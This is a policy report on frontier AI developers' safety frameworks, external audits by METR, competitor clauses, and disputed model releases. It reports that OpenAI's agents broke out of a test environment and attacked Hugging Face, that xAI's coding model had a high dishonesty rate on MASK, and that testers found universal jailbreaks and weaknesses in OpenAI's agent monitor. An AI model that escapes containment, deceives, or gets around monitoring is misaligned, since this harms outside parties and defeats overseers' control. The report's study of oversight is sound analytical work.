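The trust had not demanded an outside review of the Risk Report of 14 August by the time it was published. METR later published reviews of two sections, the one on misalignment on 20 October and the one on automated research on 5 November. It lists no review of the section on chemical and biological weapons, a subject in which it says it lacks expertise.

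The reviews appeared 67 and 83 days after the report. The report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so its evidence was 16 weeks old when the second review appeared. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had tested separately before its release.

On the same day as the second review, METR published a much deeper study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

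Readers have to take much of this on trust. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted in a post that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In the post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

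Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. If so, one of the two conditions for compulsory review is met. McCandlish promised an analysis of where the company stood. But under the policy only Anthropic's own conclusion counts, so the company decides whether it must submit to review, even when a reviewer with access to its internal data has reason to think it must.

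### Four levels of assurance

These projects differed so much in depth that calling them all "independent review" is not very informative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Typical work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, with some unpublished information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
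| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work across the company, with interviews, internal records and repeats of some of its tests | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including inspections of hardware and unannounced visits | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

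Brundage and colleagues judged that the best practice at the end of 2025 had reached AAL-1, and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of their many co-authors work at METR, but the rating is a low one, since an auditor at this level largely accepts a company's statements without checking them. They expected the technical and organisational groundwork for AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take longer.

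METR's May review of the February report fits AAL-1. METR's assessment of the four companies was broader, covering whole organisations and unreleased models, but it lasted about a month and relied heavily on what the companies chose to provide. The 11-week study at Anthropic came closest to AAL-2, with months of access, internal data and interviews. But it addressed only one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also examine how the company makes decisions and confirm that the tested models are the ones in use.

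Some reviewers have tested safeguards directly. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the company's description of its safeguards, but it covers only what the reviewers attacked.

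The levels help explain how much a clean result shows. An AAL-1 auditor who tested Anthropic's public product could have correctly reported that the biological-weapons filters worked there, but would have missed the contractors' chats, which the filters did not cover. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole.

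### What happens when the auditor's client pays

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to get a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

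The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants over two years, and randomly assigned 233 of the plants to new rules. At those plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians returned to some plants unannounced to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

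Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters cut the most.

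The auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of them together.

Credit ratings illustrate the risk of having reviewers paid by those they review. Banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities they wanted to sell, and Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

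METR has removed the most obvious part of this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment from the companies for its evaluations. But it does accept free access and tokens (credit for using the models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. More importantly, it can't do this work unless companies give it access, which donations can't replace. An AI reviewer who is too critical risks losing that access, much as a Gujarat auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing a fee.

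A company can also shape an unpaid review by setting its limits. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI. They covered events from 26 June to 13 July, but not earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also redact unpublished information.

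The most transferable lesson from Gujarat is that companies should not choose their own auditors. Random assignment makes little sense with so few qualified auditors, but a regulator or a body like Anthropic's trust could choose them, and a common fund could pay them. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3 and above, they would bar the audited company from paying the auditor.

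Repeat measurements are harder to use for safety arguments than for chimney emissions. Two technicians can compare their readings with a legal limit, but experts who read the same safety argument can honestly disagree. A second reviewer could still rerun some tests or repeat a survey with neutral wording, which would have exposed most of the faults METR found.

The effect on AI companies might be weaker than the effect on plants in Gujarat, where the regulator could punish a plant after an honest report and even close it in serious cases. When METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, Anthropic suffered only some embarrassment. AI reviewers are also unlikely to be as corrupt as the old Gujarat auditors, who competed for small fees and whose reports few people read. METR, for example, publishes under its own name and would lose much of its influence if it were caught hiding a danger.

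### Secrecy, cost and a shortage of reviewers

Developers have good reasons to keep some details from the public. A full account of how Anthropic sped up its research could help rivals, and a full account of a weapons test could help terrorists. Neither risk justifies keeping the details from a reviewer, who can read them on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement and publish only a judgment.

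However, reviewers can leak confidential information or be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. As reviewers collect secrets from several developers, they become more attractive targets, so they will need security closer to that of the companies they review.

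Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. For a company of Anthropic's size, the staff time and any delay to a release would probably cost more than the fee. For a small developer the fee could be a burden, which is a reason to start with the companies with the most capable models.

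The shortage of reviewers is the most serious of the three objections. METR carried out or took part in almost every project described here, and one nonprofit judging a whole industry alone would be a poor safeguard. The main obstacle is that few people understand both the models and the dangers, and the developers compete to hire them. Money is a smaller obstacle, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

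Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for each part of a review, and that an accreditation scheme could help new auditors enter the field. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of American public companies. Without it, rapid growth in auditing could produce firms that sell lenient audits. The most urgent gap in expertise is in chemical and biological weapons, where many of the experts work in government laboratories. Those laboratories could lend staff to a review before a new auditing profession forms.

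## When a rival's conduct changes the requirement

A competitor clause in a developer's framework makes a safety requirement depend on what rival developers do. The safeguards the developer must have for a model can then change even when the model and the evidence about it stay the same. Anyone judging a safety claim under such a framework also needs to know what rivals are doing, and usually has to learn this from the developer making the claim.

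OpenAI's clause lets the company loosen its requirements when a rival is careless. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 so that some requirements apply only when its rivals are careful or far behind.

### OpenAI's four conditions

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

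Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause applies only if the rival released its model without comparable safeguards.

Confirming what a rival has done may be difficult. Anyone with an account can attack the filters on a rival's public model, but outsiders can't easily see how well the rival protects the model's files or monitors how its staff use it. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), the company's leaders admitted that they did not know whether other labs followed comparable standards. OpenAI could probably confirm that a rival had released a model with weak filters, but little else.

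The promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly is useful to outsiders because a secret adjustment would breach the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have announced one. When its Astra model approached the Critical level for hacking in August 2026, the company became stricter. It paused work on Astra until it had better security and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI is rewriting its framework and may drop the clause.

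Google DeepMind and Meta have looser versions. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether others did. The company did not promise to announce a decision made on that basis or to remain more careful than its least careful rival.

Meta built a comparison with rivals' models into its risk threshold. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable the scenario. It would then not need to invoke an exception, so outsiders might never learn that the rival's release had affected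 the decision.

### What replaced Anthropic's pause commitment

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safety measures fell behind.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened over time. According to GovAI, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,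 Anthropic would in return acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and lobby the US government for regulation.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so reaching one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some protections for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", an explanation that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats.

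GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker protections and promises to strengthen them only if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic describes three such scenarios in an appendix, which leaves out the case in the last row of the table.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
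|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while its lead lasts |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed |
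| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | Not listed | Nothing specific, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover |

Both promises to delay cover "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic itself has concluded can automate AI research. Both also require evidence about rivals that Anthropic may never have. If the evidence is unclear, the promise doesn't apply, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a delay. The burden fell the other way when Anthropic took its precaution with Claude Opus 4.

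The appendix omits what is probably the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With rivals that close, Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead, and a single careless company means that not all competitors have strong safety measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same objection to a June 2026 slowdown pledge, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because it applied only if every rival joined.

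Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and doesn't expect it to solve the coordination problem. He argues that a stricter rule could force a company into an expensive pause that nobody thought was a good idea, because companies know so little about their rivals' safeguards. But he also thinks similar promises from every developer could do a good deal to prevent a race to the bottom.

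### Pressure to find that a model is not dangerous

Another reason Karnofsky gave for the rewrite was that the old policy put pressure on the company's judgment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, for biological weapons or automated research, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown. He thought this could have badly damaged the company with little benefit to the public, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked these abilities or that the safeguards would be ready in time.

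Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. His account of the pressure is valuable because a company has little reason to publicize it, though he was also arguing to remove the rule he blamed for it. His assurance about the calls is weaker evidence, since people under pressure are poorly placed to notice how it affects them. The staff survey in the February report, with its one-sided follow-up, was the kind of evidence that such pressure could distort.

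The new policy reduces the pressure by making it easier to admit that a model is dangerous. Anthropic can now write in a Risk Report that the risk is high and carry on, provided it explains why. Anthropic should therefore report risks more honestly, but a finding of danger is also less likely to make it stop.

Anthropic still faces some pressure when it judges whether a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, because crossing it makes the promises to delay relevant and may make an external review compulsory. The company therefore had a practical reason to disagree when a METR researcher argued in November that it had already crossed the threshold.

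### Testing the argument for depending on rivals

Anthropic argues that the risk from AI depends on what all developers do, and that if one of them pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. It concludes that a developer should not bind itself to burdensome requirements that its rivals ignore.

Risk does depend on every developer, but rivals matter more for some dangers than for others. If a careless rival offers an equally capable model, attackers who want help with a weapon will choose the one with weaker filters, so a careful developer's filters don't prevent much harm while the rival's model is available. But if the danger is that a model sabotages the company that built it, each company's precautions reduce a risk that exists whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for accidents and sabotage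 inside the company.

The claim about a lone pause is harder to test, and Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation had not yet arisen. The nearest evidence comes from later in 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The pause is partial because smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI wrote that its own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

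Neither company has stopped competing. Google kept going, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But Google DeepMind is not the least careful developer. That summer, the Future of Life Institute had given it the same overall grade as OpenAI and a much better one than xAI. A short pause benefits the closest competitor, which may be just as careful as the company that paused.

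The premise is fairly convincing for pauses of a year or more, but weak for pauses of a few weeks. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a year-long pause could let many developers catch up. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's future security requirements might have meant pausing for years.

People also disagree about how rivals and governments would have reacted to a pause. The GovAI authors think it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky expects that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. The events of November don't settle this. OpenAI called for shared safety standards within hours of Amodei's announcement, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had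 already hinted at a pact between companies in September, so Amodei may not have been the cause.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion applies only to requirements that would put a company far behind. Anthropic accepts this limit for its ASL-3 protections, which it promises to maintain whatever its rivals do. A developer could also promise to delay a release when its safety work is unfinished, for example by up to six weeks. Amodei called a delay of that length "very substantial" in such a close race, but Anthropic has shown that a leading company can choose one.

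### What a relative standard allows

Whether an argument from marginal risk gives a sensible answer depends on how a developer measures what its model adds.

In the earlier example of two developers with risks of 2 and 10, the careful one can let its own risk rise from 2 to just under 10 if it promises only to stay "more protective" than its rival. If attackers choose the easiest model, the total may remain close to 10. If the two risks are separate, as with sabotage inside each company, the total rises from 12 to nearly 20.

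OpenAI's clause should prevent this, because it also requires OpenAI to judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase is meaningful. Suppose every developer considers a 10% increase too small to matter, and measures it against the most recent model on the market. The first developer releases a model that is 10% riskier than the last one, and the next developer takes that model as its baseline and adds another 10%. After ten such releases, the newest model is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as risky as the original baseline.

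A fixed baseline would prevent this drift. If everyone measured against the risk on a set date, the first developer would use up the whole 10% and the next would have to stop. Developers would still have to count the total risk from all models.

Anthropic's rules for these arguments are more demanding than OpenAI's. If Anthropic decides that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because it would add little to that risk, it has to describe in its Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and how this affected its decision. It also has to explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Readers can at least see that the company is using the argument, though the comparison will often rest on guesses about rivals' unpublished work.

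### A broken promise or an honest correction

Critics of the rewrite say that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, had publicly rebuked a critic who doubted this, writing that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later said he had only meant that the policy showed what the conditions were, not that they would never change.

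The written policy gives Anthropic a better defence than these conversations do, because it always allowed revisions and had an escape clause. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Anyone who joined or supported the company because of that impression has a fair complaint, even if the new policy is better. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking its promise.

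thezvi also worries about the example Anthropic has set. If the company best known for safety says that it can't be expected to hold back alone, others will feel freer to press ahead. GovAI shares this concern, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. xAI removed its numerical limits four months after the rewrite, though nothing shows that it was following Anthropic.

Another question is who decides when the exception applies. thezvi fears that pointing to a worse competitor will become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead, however great the risk. He promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that significantly hurt the company. The six-week delay is some evidence against his prediction, but it is short, and Anthropic decides when it ends.

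Tech Trenches adds that outsiders can't check how long the delay is because they never saw the original start date. But Anthropic also disclosed a delay of more than a month in a securities filing on 26 October. Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund's assessment for GovAI is mixed. They disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or left the promise in the policy and used the escape clause to avoid pausing, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open change with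 new Risk Reports, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

They still think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. These suggestions are hard to object to, since neither would slow the company down much.

### A simple model of a race

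In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used game theory to study how competition affects safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus s, and the fastest team wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − s.

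In the simplest case, skill also lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Suppose two teams know their skills are 0.8 and 0.5. The weaker team loses nothing by dropping safety entirely, so it does, and reaches a speed of 0.5. The stronger team can keep a safety level of 0.3 and still win, if ties go to the stronger team. Its safety level equals its lead in skill, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

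If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the teams have to weigh the odds. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount x raises its chance of winning by about x, which is worth s × x to it. But it also makes any victory less safe, which costs it x/n on average. The two effects balance when

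s = 1/n

The safety level is 0.5 with two teams and 0.1 with ten. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages 1/(n + 1) for n teams.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, and so does knowing how skilled the rivals are. A leader that knows its rival is close behind gives up nearly all its safety precautions, and large leads are too rare to offset this.

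The model covers only information about how capable each team is, so it is not an argument against AI companies being open about their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI need to know about their rivals' safeguards for their clauses to work properly, and a company could publish evidence about its safeguards without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, so they should not be read as forecasts. If each team valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, two teams that knew nobody's skill would both choose full safety, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. If everyone's skill were public, it would fall from 67% to about 42%. If skill varied four times as widely, cutting safety would win fewer races, and two teams that knew nobody's skill would again choose full safety.

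The model also has a single winner who takes everything, whereas in reality several AI companies sell competing products at the same time. In the model, every safety measure slows a team down, no regulator can punish a careless team, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. The final assumption is that a team with no rivals would always choose full safety, so competition can only reduce safety. That assumption is doubtful, because a monopolist has no customers to lose to a safer product and may become careless.

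### When rivalry improves safety

The model gives a different result if safety helps a team to win. Suppose customers prefer safer systems, and the extra revenue lets a team recover half the speed it loses to safety. Cutting safety then gains a team only half as much speed, so the safety level in the race without information doubles to 2/n, which means full safety for two teams. If the extra revenue more than made up for the lost speed, every team would choose full safety, however many there were.

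Evidence from English hospitals suggests that this happens when buyers can see only some aspects of quality. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local purchasers, who could bargain over price and see how long patients waited but had little information about death rates. In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that where competition was stronger, waiting times improved but more patients died after heart attacks. Hospitals had reduced waits at the expense of care that purchasers could not see.

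In 2006 the government let patients choose between hospitals, at prices it fixed nationally. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, compared areas with more and less scope for competition. This time competition saved lives without raising costs. Hospitals could no longer win business by charging less, so they had to attract patients in other ways.

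AI companies today are closer to the hospitals of the 1990s. They compete on price, and customers can easily see how fast a model is, how well it writes code and how often it refuses requests, but not how well the company protects the model's files or whether its filters cover every user. Bad treatment harms a hospital's own patients, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it. Competition will therefore probably improve the kinds of safety that customers notice and need, such as reliability, much more than it improves protection against catastrophe.

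Amodei believes that competition for staff can fill part of the gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the company in the lead, whose position also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He doesn't think this trade-off is worthwhile while even the best safety practices are inadequate.

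A common rule would avoid this trade-off. Altman told Fortune in September that the industry needed to put competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). But any member could leave a private pact, and competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei would prefer a law, and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This would reduce the loss from delay in the earlier release rule, at least among the companies that the law covered.

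Chinese developers would not be among them. If American progress stopped during each 90-day wait, two to four waits would use up a lead of six to 12 months. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could continue other research during the waits, but it would grow with every new model. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on AI safety and to keep its export controls.

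## How standards gave way or held at release

A competitor clause at least lets a developer loosen a requirement openly, but no developer in the cases below appears to have used one. In three disputed releases, xAI said that a score over its limit was no serious concern, OpenAI said that a requirement did not apply, and Google said that tests of an earlier model covered its new product. In two other cases, OpenAI slowed or cancelled a model. Much of the evidence about the disputed releases comes from the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, so it needs checking against the companies' own documents.

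### Missing reports in 2025

Most complaints in 2025 were simpler. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. The same month it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

Google had meanwhile released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (its name for a system card), as Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a card, according to Nolan's (2025) *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI published one in August.

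Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and the fact that its report came late doesn't prove otherwise. But the public was using the model before outsiders could check what those tests had found.

### xAI's Grok Code Fast 1

The clearest breach, and the oldest of the three, involved xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, made a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark its criterion for deploying a system. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for the new coding model, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

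xAI offered two reasons for not worrying. The model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4, and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Yet earlier in the same card xAI wrote that people could use the model for general chat, and gave this as its reason for running the usual tests, MASK included. So the company ran the honesty test because the model might serve as a chatbot, then discounted the result because it probably wouldn't.

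The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its own rule. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* quotes Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog AI Lab Watch, who accused the company of "trying to do so quietly". AI Lab Watch also published the post, so the two criticisms are not independent. "Quietly" seems only half fair, since xAI published the score itself. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent than with a chatbot, because an agent acts as well as talks.

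xAI faced no legal penalty that anyone has reported, and SB 53 was not yet in force. Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave that model a dishonesty rate of 49% when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. (Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate, which is a slip.) Both scores met the limit, and both were worse than Grok 4's. MASK has 1,000 questions, so if they are a fair sample of situations that tempt a model to lie, the margin of error is about three points either way. The true rate for the reasoning version could have been anywhere from 46% to 52%. The same card shows the rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's wrong answer, rising from 7% to about 20%, but xAI had set no limit for that.

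The limit was still in the December framework but was gone in June 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", a regraded version of MASK, and treats it as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The regrading has a decent justification, since the original scoring counted obvious role-play as lying. But xAI gives only the new score, so readers can't tell how much of the drop from 49% comes from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading.

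### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" once a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. These safeguards protect against a model that works against the OpenAI staff who use it. In the neighbouring column, OpenAI describes the risk that a model able to get past its controls could undermine its tracking of all other risks, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The list of requirements does not repeat the "in conjunction with" qualification.

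On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of the company's hacking benchmarks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it met the High threshold but could not rule it out, so the company took precautions, much as Anthropic had done with ASL-3. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI is "activating the associated safeguards". For customers, these included automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often used the riskier hacking features. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, according to Fortune (2026).

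OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex with a system that reviewed the model's work after the fact. The company conceded in the card that such monitoring cannot prevent harm as an adequate safeguard must. It defended this by saying it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

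The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

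The framework's wording favors the critics, but OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the document. In the entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if every model with High hacking ability already needed the safeguards, though it would still matter for models rated High in biology.

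OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend than its reading of the clause. It took precautions for hacking because it could not rule out the ability, but took none for autonomy because it had no evidence of the ability. The outside evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reported in *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex finished none of its multi-stage attack scenarios and planned poorly over long stretches. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. If OpenAI had also taken precautions for autonomy unless it could rule the ability out, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of the clause.

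The argument about misalignment also drew attention away from the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI judged the risk from undiscovered universal jailbreaks "sufficiently minimized", mainly because the jailbreaks would be hard to find and OpenAI could still catch the people who used them. Testers hired by OpenAI had found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, that jailbreak got forbidden answers to 78% of a test set.

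California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding has been made public. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, reportedly working by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, so the attack doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it does suggest that the condition OpenAI had read into its rule was met within about five months.

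### Google's updated Deep Think

Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by Gallagher, to evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses more computing on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Part of that gap comes from the extra computing, so the scores are not a like-for-like comparison.

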